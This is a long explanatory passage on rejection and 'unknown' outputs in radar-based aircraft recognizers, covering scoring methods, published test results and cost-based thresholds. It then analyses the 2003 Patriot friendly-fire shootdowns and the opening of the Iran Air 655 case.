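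Recognizers that lack such a check keep assigning types as the data get worse. Many aircraft recognizers work from a range profile, a one-dimensional radar image that shows how strongly each slice of the aircraft along the line of sight reflects. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes a network that identifies aircraft from range profiles under noise and jamming. On simulated profiles of 12 aircraft types, it identified about 80 percent correctly when the noise carried ten times the energy of the echo. When the jamming was also ten times as strong as the echo, accuracy fell to about 76 percent, which is impressive for such bad data but still means that about one in four identifications was wrong.

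### Why a high score doesn't prove a match

Most neural networks turn their raw scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If the raw scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability for type i is

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … )

This formula gives the F-16 a probability of 99.3 percent in both the clear match and the novelty case in the table. Each score in the novelty case is exactly 6 lower than in the clear match, but the formula depends only on the differences between scores, so the probability is the same. A recognizer that rejects everything below 90 percent would reject the ambiguous and noisy tracks but report the new object as an F-16.

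*An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* explains that softmax has to distribute all the probability among the known classes even when the input belongs to none of them. The 99.3 percent is therefore the probability that the object is an F-16 if it is one of the four types in the library. It doesn't account for the chance that the object is something else.

A minimum raw score of, say, 7 would reject the new object in the table. But a high raw score shows only that the measurements resemble those of an F-16. A new drone of similar shape might score 9, and so might a decoy built to imitate an F-16.

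The measurements may not even come from the object. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) studied networks that recognize ground vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which are radar pictures of the ground made with a moving antenna. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image of a dataset with 40 vehicle types, then trained and tested a network on what was left. Using only the ground around each vehicle, the network still picked the right type 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. On scenes that the network had not seen in training, the same kind of test gave only 6.9 percent.

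An aircraft in flight usually has less clutter around it than a truck in a field. But if all the recordings of one aircraft type were made at the same test range or with the same radar settings, a recognizer could learn signs of the range or settings instead of the aircraft, and still score high on similar recordings.

### How recognizers decide to reject

Score-based methods use the network's output. The simplest puts a threshold on the highest softmax probability, which has the weakness just described. Another uses the highest raw score. A third uses the "energy" score, which, apart from its sign, is the logarithm of the softmax denominator. For the examples in the table, that logarithm is 10.0 for the clear match, 10.6 for the ambiguous track, 4.0 for the new object and 3.3 for the noisy one. A cutoff at 7 rejects the new object and the noisy one but accepts the ambiguous track, so rejecting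 all three also requires a probability threshold. *Open-Set Recognition of Human Activities from Head-Mounted Inertial Sensor* cites earlier research in which raw scores and energy scores flagged unfamiliar inputs better than softmax probabilities did.

Distance-based methods use the list of numbers that the network computes from the input just before it scores the types. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists, so the distance between lists can measure how far a new input is from the training examples. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) applied such a method to radar images of vehicles. The network produced 256 numbers per image. The researchers scaled each list, as a vector, to the same length, measured the distance from a new image to its nearest neighbors in a reference set, and set the threshold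 so that about 1 percent of the reference images would fall outside it.

OpenMax combines scores with distances and adds an explicit "unknown" class. The designer finds the average position of each known type in the network's internal numbers from examples the network classified correctly. The most distant of those examples show how far from the average a real member of the type can be, and the designer fits a statistical curve (a Weibull distribution) to their distances. When a new input arrives, the software checks its distance to the best-scoring types. If the distance would be extreme for a real member, the software moves part of that type's score to "unknown". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that this lets a recognizer reject many misleading inputs that would otherwise get a confident label.

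*Open Horizons* (2025) compared four rejection methods on the same networks, using ordinary pictures rather than radar data. It measured them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen known object gets a more "known-looking" score than a randomly chosen unknown one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With ResNet-50, an older network, the energy score reached 0.65 and a nearest-neighbor distance only 0.53. With CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, they reached 0.87 and 0.88. Neither method was better on both networks, and the choice of network made far more difference than the choice between these two methods.

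### Reading the published figures

Someone setting rules for a crew needs two rates at the threshold that the system will actually use: the share of unknown objects that the recognizer accepts as known types, and the share of known objects that it rejects. Many papers give AUROC instead, which summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. A rough conversion is possible if one assumes that the scores of known and unknown objects form two bell curves of equal width:

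| AUROC | Unknowns accepted if the recognizer rejects 5% of knowns | Unknowns accepted if it rejects 1% of knowns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68% | 87% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 50% |

The table's numbers are calculated on the assumption that scores follow bell curves, which real scores don't do exactly. For CLIP with the energy score, the same calculation predicts that a recognizer rejecting 95 percent of the unknowns will also reject 51 percent of the knowns, but *Open Horizons* measured 38 percent. The table can therefore be off by a good deal, but it shows why a recognizer with a seemingly good AUROC of 0.90 can still accept a large share of the unknown objects.

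How the testers chose the threshold also matters. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a study of software that recognizes individual radio transmitters, reports two figures separately. The first uses a threshold set on the test data, at the point where the software accepts 90 percent of the known transmitters. The second uses a threshold fixed beforehand on earlier data. Only the second resembles what a unit in the field will get, because the unit can't tune its threshold on aircraft it hasn't yet encountered.

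### What recent tests found

*JointHRRP-Net* reports the test closest to air defense. It divided the 12 simulated aircraft types into nine known and three unknown ones and applied OpenMax under the same jamming conditions. The recognizer accepted 99.75 percent of the known aircraft, rejecting one in 400, and correctly named 96.29 percent of the known aircraft. The AUROC was 0.905. The results don't include the share of unknown aircraft that the recognizer accepted, which a commander would most want to know.

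If the AUROC and the acceptance rate rest on the same score, the recognizer accepted at least 9 percent of the unknowns. Had it accepted fewer while accepting 99.75 percent of the knowns, its AUROC would have been higher than 0.905. The bell-curve arithmetic gives a share of about 83 percent, but that figure depends on a guess about the shape of the curve. A recognizer can accept nearly all the known aircraft by hardly ever rejecting anything, so the 99.75 percent means little without the share of unknowns accepted.

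*The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) tested neural networks on radar images of ground vehicles. The networks had to identify ten vehicle types and reject "confusers", which are vehicles of any other type. The training data included three confuser types labeled "none of these". The test also included confuser types that were not in the training data.

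Their best results came from combining 25 networks trained on simulated images plus 250 real ones. The combination correctly named 92 percent of images of the ten listed types and had an AUROC of 0.95. When confusers were included, overall accuracy fell to between 74 and 76 percent. The researchers attributed much of the drop to confusers that the software named as two particular listed vehicle types. With no real images in training, the AUROC was about 0.80, and combining networks gave lower accuracy on the listed types than using a single network.

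In *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) trained a recognizer on infrared images of seven types of military equipment and tested it on those plus four unknowns: a pickup truck, an SUV, a T-72 tank and a ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun. Their method adds a second network that checks whether the first network's answer is plausible. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 for rejection and named 83 percent of the known vehicles correctly. When they switched both networks to a different design, accuracy on known vehicles rose by one percentage point, but the AUROC fell to 0.82. A buyer who compares recognizers only by their accuracy on known types could therefore pick the one that is worse at rejecting unknowns.

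Rainey and colleagues, at U.S. Navy and Air Force research centers and a contractor, fixed the threshold beforehand. They trained 50 networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types, with heavy noise added so that the networks would also work on real images, and looked closely at four of them. The threshold was meant to reject about 1 percent of images like those in training. These are the rejection rates for the four networks, using the distance to the single nearest neighbor:

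| Test images | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Simulated images with noise added, as in training | 1.3–1.6% |
| Simulated images without the noise | 48–92% |
| Real images of the same ten types | 16–32% |
| Real images of two of those types from a steeper angle | 82–96% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% |
| Pure random noise | 100% |

Every vehicle in the first four rows belongs to a type that the networks were trained to recognize. The networks rejected between one in six and one in three of the ordinary real images, far more than the 1 percent that the threshold was supposed to allow. An air defense system with a similar rejection rate would label many familiar aircraft "unknown" when radar conditions differed from the training data.

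The rejections were also a poor predictor of whether a network would have been wrong. The networks named most of the noise-free simulated images correctly, even though the distance test rejected about half or more of them. At the steeper angle, the network with the most rejections was also the most accurate of the four. A novelty rejection can therefore mean either a new type or a familiar type measured under new conditions.

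Shaya found the opposite failure, in which the network names the wrong known type. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and of ten other types only at a different angle. When the two angles were 15 degrees apart, the network mistook 26.4 percent of the test images of those ten types for one of the 30. The share rose to 68.7 percent at 30 degrees and 89.5 percent at 45 degrees. The network had apparently learned that an image from the test angle must show one of the 30 types it had seen there.

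Shaya concludes that gaps in a library produce confident wrong names rather than an "unknown" output. The experiment supports the claim about wrong names. It is weaker evidence about rejection, because the networks had no reject output and Shaya counted labels without reporting the networks' confidence in them. A recognizer with a good threshold might have rejected some of the inputs that these networks misnamed.

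As a remedy, Shaya suggests that a system that knows its viewing angle compare it with the angles of the library entries for each candidate type, and pass the image to an analyst if the nearest entry is too far away. This check doesn't depend on the scores. Something similar should work for aircraft, since a track's position and heading give a fair estimate of the radar's viewing angle. *Non-Cooperative Target Recognition by Means of Singular Value Decomposition* points out that the shape of a range profile depends strongly on that angle.

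### Look-alikes and very different objects

The tests with photographs and random noise produced perfect rejection, but crews don't need help telling such inputs from aircraft. The unknowns that matter in air defense are mostly other aircraft, and some will be new versions of aircraft already in the library.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, 2025) compared close and distant unknowns directly, using camera images. Object-detection software was more likely to mistake unfamiliar objects for known ones when they resembled each other, and more likely to miss unfamiliar objects altogether when they were very different from known ones. NORAD's radar filters caused a version of the second problem before February 2023.

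The military results only partly fit this pattern. The confusers that Flynn and colleagues used were other vehicles, and the software misidentified many of them as listed vehicles, as one would expect of look-alikes. But Cuellar and colleagues also ran two tests in which the unknowns should have been easier to tell apart by eye. When the network was trained only on tracked vehicles and the unknowns had wheels, the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.79. With the roles reversed, it was 0.87. One of the older methods they compared scored 0.45 in the reversed test, slightly worse than chance.

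These splits changed the known types as well as the unknown ones, so they don't isolate the effect of resemblance. They suggest that a network may miss a difference that is obvious to a person, such as wheels instead of tracks, if it never had to use that difference in training. It seems safest to test an air defense recognizer against the aircraft types most likely to appear and to report the results for each type separately, because an average over easy and hard unknowns could hide an enemy type that the software always mistakes for a friendly fighter.

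### A type is not an allegiance

Even a correct type label may not show which side an aircraft belongs to, as with the French-made jets of the Gulf War. Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have both flown the Su-27 fighter and the Su-25 attack aircraft against each other. The ground-vehicle labels in Cuellar and colleagues' dataset have the same limitation, since they include the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry vehicle, which both armies use.

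If a sector has 30 Su-27s in the air, 20 enemy and 10 allied, an aircraft correctly labeled "Su-27" has a 67 percent chance of being hostile, and a better recognizer can't improve on that. The crew needs other kinds of evidence, such as an IFF reply or where the aircraft took off.

A novelty rejection is even weaker evidence of allegiance, because a new drone missing from the library may belong to an enemy or an ally. How far a rejection should raise or lower suspicion depends on how many friendly, neutral and hostile aircraft of unlisted types are likely to be in the area.

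An ambiguity rejection can provide more evidence of allegiance than a correct label. If the recognizer can't decide between an F-16 and an F/A-18, and only friendly forces fly either of them in the theater, the crew has good evidence that the aircraft is friendly without knowing its type. The crew can draw this inference only if the system reports both candidates. The inference also assumes that the object is one of the two, so the evidence is weaker if similar-looking aircraft are in the area.

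### Chow's rule

The standard rule for setting the threshold goes back to a 1957 paper by the engineer C. K. Chow. In its simplest form, the rule assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct label, 1 to a wrong label, and c to a rejection. If the most likely type has probability p, naming it has an expected penalty of 1 − p, the chance of being wrong. Rejecting always has a penalty of c, so the recognizer should reject whenever p is less than 1 − c.

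*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers two classes with c = 0.2. The software should name a class only if its probability is above 0.8, so it only needs to determine reliably whether the probability exceeds that threshold. It doesn't need to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96, since both lead to the same decision. With two classes, rejection is useful only if c is less than 0.5, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

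Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. If they come from a softmax over a fixed library, the rule can reject an object that resembles several known types but may accept one that isn't in the library, as in the table above, where the new object got 99 percent. The simple version of the rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In air defense, mistaking an F-16 for an F/A-18 may do no harm, while mistaking an airliner for a bomber can kill hundreds of people.

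### Three choices with unequal costs

It therefore makes sense to apply the same reasoning to the decision that matters, which is whether to treat the track as hostile. Let p now stand for the probability that the track is hostile, given all the evidence. The crew has three options, and each has an expected cost:

- Calling the track hostile costs (1 − p) × F, where F is again the loss from shooting down a friend or an airliner.
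- Calling it friendly costs p × L, where L is again the loss from letting an attacker through.
- Calling it neither, and waiting for more evidence, costs W.

These costs assume that the crew acts on the label.

If F is 1,000, L is 100 and W is 5, calling the track hostile is better than waiting only if (1 − p) × 1,000 is less than 5, which means p must be above 0.995. Calling it friendly is better than waiting only if p × 100 is less than 5, so p must be below 0.05. When p is between 0.05 and 0.995, the crew should call it neither.

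The Su-27 from the mixed sector, at 0.67, falls well inside that band. Even where only the enemy flies a given type, a recognizer's label alone would rarely be enough. *JointHRRP-Net* classified about 96 percent of known aircraft correctly, but that figure is an average under test conditions and excludes unknown types.

The band gets narrower as waiting becomes more expensive:

| Cost of waiting | Call it friendly if p is below | Call it hostile if p is above |
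|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.995 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| About 91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In general, the lower limit is W/L and the upper limit is 1 − W/F. The two limits are equal when W = F × L/(F + L), which is about 91 in this example. Waiting is then never the best option, and the crew returns to the single threshold given earlier, F/(F + L).

The risk of waiting grows during an engagement. Ten more seconds of observation add almost no risk when an aircraft first appears 100 kilometers away, but waiting may let it through when only a few seconds remain before the last useful moment to launch. The same probability of 0.96 can therefore justify waiting early in the approach and a hostile label near the end.

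Waiting is also worse if the aircraft is an attacker. Suppose the cost of waiting is 50 with an attacker and 2 with a friend, so the expected cost is 50p + 2(1 − p). The crew should then call the track hostile when p is above about 0.952 and friendly when p is below about 0.038. Compared with a flat cost of 50, the upper limit hardly changes, but the lower limit drops from 0.5 to 0.038, so the crew needs much stronger evidence to call a track friendly.

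### Who sets the costs

The weights assigned to these errors are all illustrative. No doctrine says that losing a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as missing an attacker, and the right ratio depends on what the unit is defending. The joint force commander, who already approves the identity criteria, should set the weights, with advice from lawyers and from people who know how the recognizer performs. Engineers can then calculate the thresholds from the commander's weights.

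In practice, engineers can end up deciding by default how much weight each kind of error gets. Flynn and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the share of confusers caught minus the share of listed vehicles wrongly rejected. That is reasonable for comparing methods in a laboratory, but in a fielded system it would treat a one-point rise in missed confusers as equal to a one-point rise in wrongly rejected vehicles, even if the commander disagreed. Cuellar and colleagues let the end user set the threshold according to the application's requirements and tolerance for risk.

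A commander can set a threshold without putting a number on lives. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives to explicit costs. Under the "bounded-improvement" model, the user sets a maximum error rate for the objects the software names, and the software names as many as it can within that limit. Under the "bounded-coverage" model, the user sets the minimum share of objects the software must name, and the software minimizes its error rate on those objects.

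These alternatives leave the costs unstated, but any threshold still implies some. Suppose waiting costs 5 and the commander sets the hostile threshold at 0.95 because it sounds strict. By the formula, the implied cost of shooting down a friend is then 100, which is the same as the cost of missing an attacker in the example and a tenth of the figure the commander might have given if asked.

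## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, U.S. Army Patriot units shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar. In both shootdowns, the software gave the crew a definite but wrong type. It classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and it showed a ballistic missile where an American F/A-18 was flying. A recognizer that can reject might have done better, but only under certain conditions, which the details of the two cases help identify.

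### Patriot's job in Iraq

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, Patriot was in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. UPI (2003) reported that more than 1,000 aircraft flew over Iraq every day along "airborne highways" that the military had created.

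Patriot's software sorted tracks by speed, trajectory, altitude and IFF response. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* lists the possible classes as fixed-wing or rotary-wing aircraft, anti-radiation missile and ballistic missile. The software was therefore a coarse recognizer that worked from how an object flies. In the same article, a Patriot battery commander explained that an aircraft with a broken IFF in a safe corridor is regarded as unknown but "still cannot be engaged." A radar plane or the air operations center should identify it. So an unidentified aircraft in a corridor was fairly safe as long as the software classified it as an aircraft, but different rules applied to anything classified as a missile.

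*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly jets fly that high, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft of every kind.

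When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to handle each step. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode was mostly all-or-none, so crews had few chances to influence what the software was about to do.

### The Tornado

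The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit it at about 17,900 feet, just after it had begun its descent, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

From the battery's side, the events ran like this:

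1. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar began tracking the Tornado.
2. The display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them.
3. An IFF interrogation of the track brought no reply.
4. The crew, who had about one minute to decide, fired in self-defense. Their rules of engagement allowed this.

The board of inquiry traced the wrong symbol to the classification criteria. These were "very broad" because they covered the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the threat known to exist in Iraq.

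The software treats a missing IFF reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so the missing reply helped produce the missile symbol. It also left the crew without evidence that would have contradicted the symbol. A crew that took the missing reply as confirmation of the symbol would have counted the same evidence twice.

The aircraft's IFF had passed a ground check before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any interrogation during the mission. The board thought the most likely explanation was a power supply failure, and some such failures produced no cockpit warning. The crew could have followed a procedure for returning without a working IFF, but only if they had known that theirs had failed.

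The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. Its interrogator for encrypted Mode 4 worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they may have mattered less than that suggests, since a power failure could have disabled Mode 1 as well. More broadly, McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that the battery depended on a single source of identification, which failed. With a data link, the battery could have received an identification from a radar plane.

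The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats, with little emphasis on false alarms. The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, cites the defense analyst Paul Scharre's finding that operational testing before the shootdowns had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training.

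The two governments emphasized different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the crew. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, named the transponder, the wide criteria and the rules of engagement in his statement to Parliament. The British account seems more useful to people who write the rules, because some transponders will always fail and the system needs to be safe even when they do.

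### The F-16

The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system.

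Less is public about this incident than about the others. The available accounts don't include what warning the pilot saw in the cockpit, how long he had, or which rule he fired under. StrategyPage (2003) reported that the F-16 was looking for Iraqi air defenses, and that the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. It also reported that the software apparently picked up the F-16's IFF signal and recognized the aircraft. No other account confirms this. If this is right, the pilot misidentified and attacked a battery that had correctly identified his jet.

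Pilots had reason to fear the Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air power historian Benjamin Lambeth on crews who found a Patriot radar locked on to them. They maneuvered hard, dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar) and called AWACS to get the battery to break its lock. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that the Patriot was one of his main concerns.

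### The F/A-18

White died on 2 April. He was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, on the way back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

By then, Patriot units had changed their procedures. Hawley reports that after the Tornado shootdown, they put their launchers on standby but left the engagement software in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted to check targets again before anything fired. This was risky because returning a launcher to ready status removed the only thing preventing an automatic launch.

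The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the Central Command findings. One battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command center, which designated the flight path a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made all three groups "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

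In the Post's account, the command center ordered a launch. In Hawley's, the center's tactical director said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* is a weak source because it is a rewritten copy of a news report, but the official summary it quotes fits Hawley's account better. According to that summary, the center ordered the battery "to launch status," and someone violated the procedures for doing so.

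Central Command's summary didn't explain how a jet came to look like a missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars created a false ballistic missile track. *Machine Failing* attributes such "ghost tracks" to several Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft. The interceptor, a newer model that turns on its own seeker near the target, searched for the nonexistent missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

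If that is what happened, the two batteries' agreement was much weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed. Agreement between radars is good evidence when each detects the missile independently, but here the radars would have produced the false track together, and their agreement would have come from the same fault.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a television reporter who had been with the battalion earlier in the campaign, adds details from unnamed Army sources. The symbol on the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself, and it looked more credible than earlier false tracks. The crew could have pressed one tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked.

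About 100 miles to the south, another crew saw the second F/A-18's classification change from unknown to ballistic missile. They had been told to launch, but they were farther away and took the time to examine the flight data. They held fire, and that pilot returned safely.

These sources also describe plenty of warning. False missile tracks had troubled a battery in Jordan before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. Riggs was in a command post in Kuwait when a contractor's employee ran in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot at what turned out to be a Navy F-18. The battalion's data recorders weren't working on the night White died, so the shootdown probably can't be reconstructed exactly.

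### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board looked at the campaign as a whole and identified three shortfalls.

- Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly." It had done so in many training exercises too, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.
- Patriot, the AWACS planes and the Navy's Aegis ships didn't share a common picture of the sky. The communication links and the means of matching one sensor's tracks to another's were missing, so a battery could be "very much alone."
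- Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack. The procedure was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust it.

In 30 days in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, far fewer than in a heavy missile attack. The board gives this as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1, though dividing the two figures gives closer to 4,600. The ratio compares totals for a month, so it doesn't describe what any crew had on its screen at one moment. With about 60 fire units deployed, the board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions." That is plausible, since 60 units each observing all 41,000 flights once would make about 2.5 million observations. With that many observations, even a very rare error will probably occur at least once.

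Patriot's rate of friendly fire depends on the denominator. The two shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties. But Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) counts only 11 engagements by American Patriot units, so 18 percent of them hit friendly aircraft. A supplier could truthfully quote either rate. The second is the relevant one for deciding when a crew should fire, because it measures how often the system was wrong when someone acted on it.

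### Would a rejection have saved them?

Rejection protects an aircraft only if the software finds that the track fits none of its types well and the crew is not allowed to fire on a track labeled "unknown." The Tornado would have failed the first condition because it met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

An invented example shows why the width of the criteria matters more than the rejection threshold. The figures in the example are not Patriot's, and the Ministry of Defence summary gives none.

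| Feature | Broad missile class | Narrow missile class | Jet descending to land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (meters a second) | 200–1,200 | 500–1,000 | 230 |
| Descent angle | 2–70° | 10–60° | 3° |
| IFF reply | None | None | None |

The jet meets every criterion of the broad class, so the software would match it to that class even if it required a complete match. The jet fails two criteria of the narrow class. However, if the enemy has bought a slower missile that nobody knows about, software using the narrow class will reject that too, and the crew will lose time while the missile approaches.

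A recognizer can also produce a rejection without narrowing anything. A silent, descending jet presumably also fits the software's class for aircraft, so a recognizer that scored both classes could have reported an ambiguity rejection, "aircraft or anti-radiation missile." That label describes the evidence in the Tornado case about as well as any could, and from it the crew would have known exactly what they needed to find out.

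A frightened crew could still have fired on a track labeled "unknown" and cited the same self-defense rule. Self-defense depends on what an object appears to be doing, as the section on identity categories explained, and this one was silent and coming toward them. To protect the Tornado, the rules would have had to require more than an ambiguous track to establish an attack, and require the crew to use some of the minute to look again. The board of inquiry thought that a delay would probably have led to reclassification, so such a rule had a good chance of working. The summary doesn't include the length of delay needed, and against a real missile the battery could have lost its radar or its crew by waiting that long.

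The F/A-18 case is harder to judge because the details of the false track are unclear. If interference produced a track with a ballistic missile's speed and arc, it would have fit the missile profile well and passed a novelty check. If the track had a jet's speed, which Riggs's account of the unpressed tab allows, a simple automatic comparison could have rejected it. The southern crew's decision to hold fire after reading the flight data suggests the second possibility, but that crew was looking at a different track.

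A quality rejection looks more promising here. The conditions that produced ghost tracks were at least partly known, so the software could have marked any missile track that appeared while neighboring radars were following an aircraft in the same place. The second battery's report would then have carried less weight. But the software would also have marked some genuine missiles, in a campaign where crews expected chemical warheads. The mark would also have had to block automatic launch, because in automatic mode, with launchers ready, the system could still fire at a track it treated as a missile, even with a warning on the screen.

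A rejection by Patriot's software would not have helped with the F-16, whose pilot was reacting to the radar lock, and might have made matters worse. A crew that gets an "unknown" will naturally keep the radar on the aircraft to learn more, and to the pilot that can look like preparation for a shot. A rule that tells crews to investigate unknowns should therefore give them a way to ask someone else, such as an AWACS crew already talking to the pilot.

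### What changed afterwards

The quickest remedy was to take the decision to fire away from the Patriot batteries. According to Hawley, after White's death the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defense, unless its own controllers approved the specific shot. This guarded against wrong labels of every kind, but it also left Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before a battery can get approval. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the arrangement was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

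In Britain, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a live IFF check with a control authority after every takeoff. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that the recommendations were "currently being implemented."

The Defense Science Board asked for a repaired Mode 4, safe return corridors, better data sharing between systems and more operator control. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command centers and software that better identifies and classifies objects and matches tracks. FlightGlobal reported a $51.4 million contract change for radar and classification upgrades, due by the end of 2007. The board also expected Patriot to have merged fully into its successor, MEADS, by about 2015, but Hawley was still writing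 about the problems of Patriot units two years later.

The change that most directly addressed the cause of the F/A-18 shootdown was a control called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. Hawley explains in *Armed Forces Journal* that when Weapon Safe is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement, so readying a launcher no longer fires it.

Training changed less. The Army's board of inquiry had said Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard, and had criticized rote drills. Instructors now include incidents like those of 2003 in training and teach crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that the Army hadn't substantially lengthened the training, and that crew members still moved on before becoming really proficient. He wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational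 tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

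## Other mistaken identifications, from 1988 to 2026

The Patriot crews of 2003 acted on a definite but wrong target type. Other mistaken shootdowns began in more varied ways, so a recognizer that could answer "unknown" is a less obvious remedy than it would be if most had begun with a wrong type. In the best documented of these other cases, the crew had already labeled the track unknown, under a local rule that also told them to assume it was an enemy.

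### Iran Air 655: "unknown assumed enemy"

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus A300 over the southern Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traces the labels on the airliner's radar track almost minute by minute, because the investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

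The airliner left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. American ships in the Gulf had a standing order to identify all tracks from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy." The "assumed enemy" part was based only on where the aircraft came from.

| Time (UTC) | What people called the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | An operator on the Vincennes enters "unknown assumed enemy" as it crosses the coast. |
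| 06:50 | The identification supervisor announces a possible F-14, and another operator tags the track "F-14" on the large display. |
| 06:51 | The ship reports an Iranian F-14 to the task force commander. An officer stands up and tells the captain it may be a commercial aircraft. |
| 06:52 | The crew address it as "Iranian F-14" on the military distress frequency and as "unknown aircraft" on the civil one. |
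| 06:53 | The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judges that it is no threat. |
| 06:54 | The captain of the Vincennes turns the firing key. |

The F-14 label came from an IFF reply that probably belonged to another aircraft. The identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His interrogator picked up replies from one distance, which he had to change by hand, and it was still set to the distance of Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew toward the ship. He saw a Mode II code that American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The ship's combat system recorded only a civil code from the airliner.

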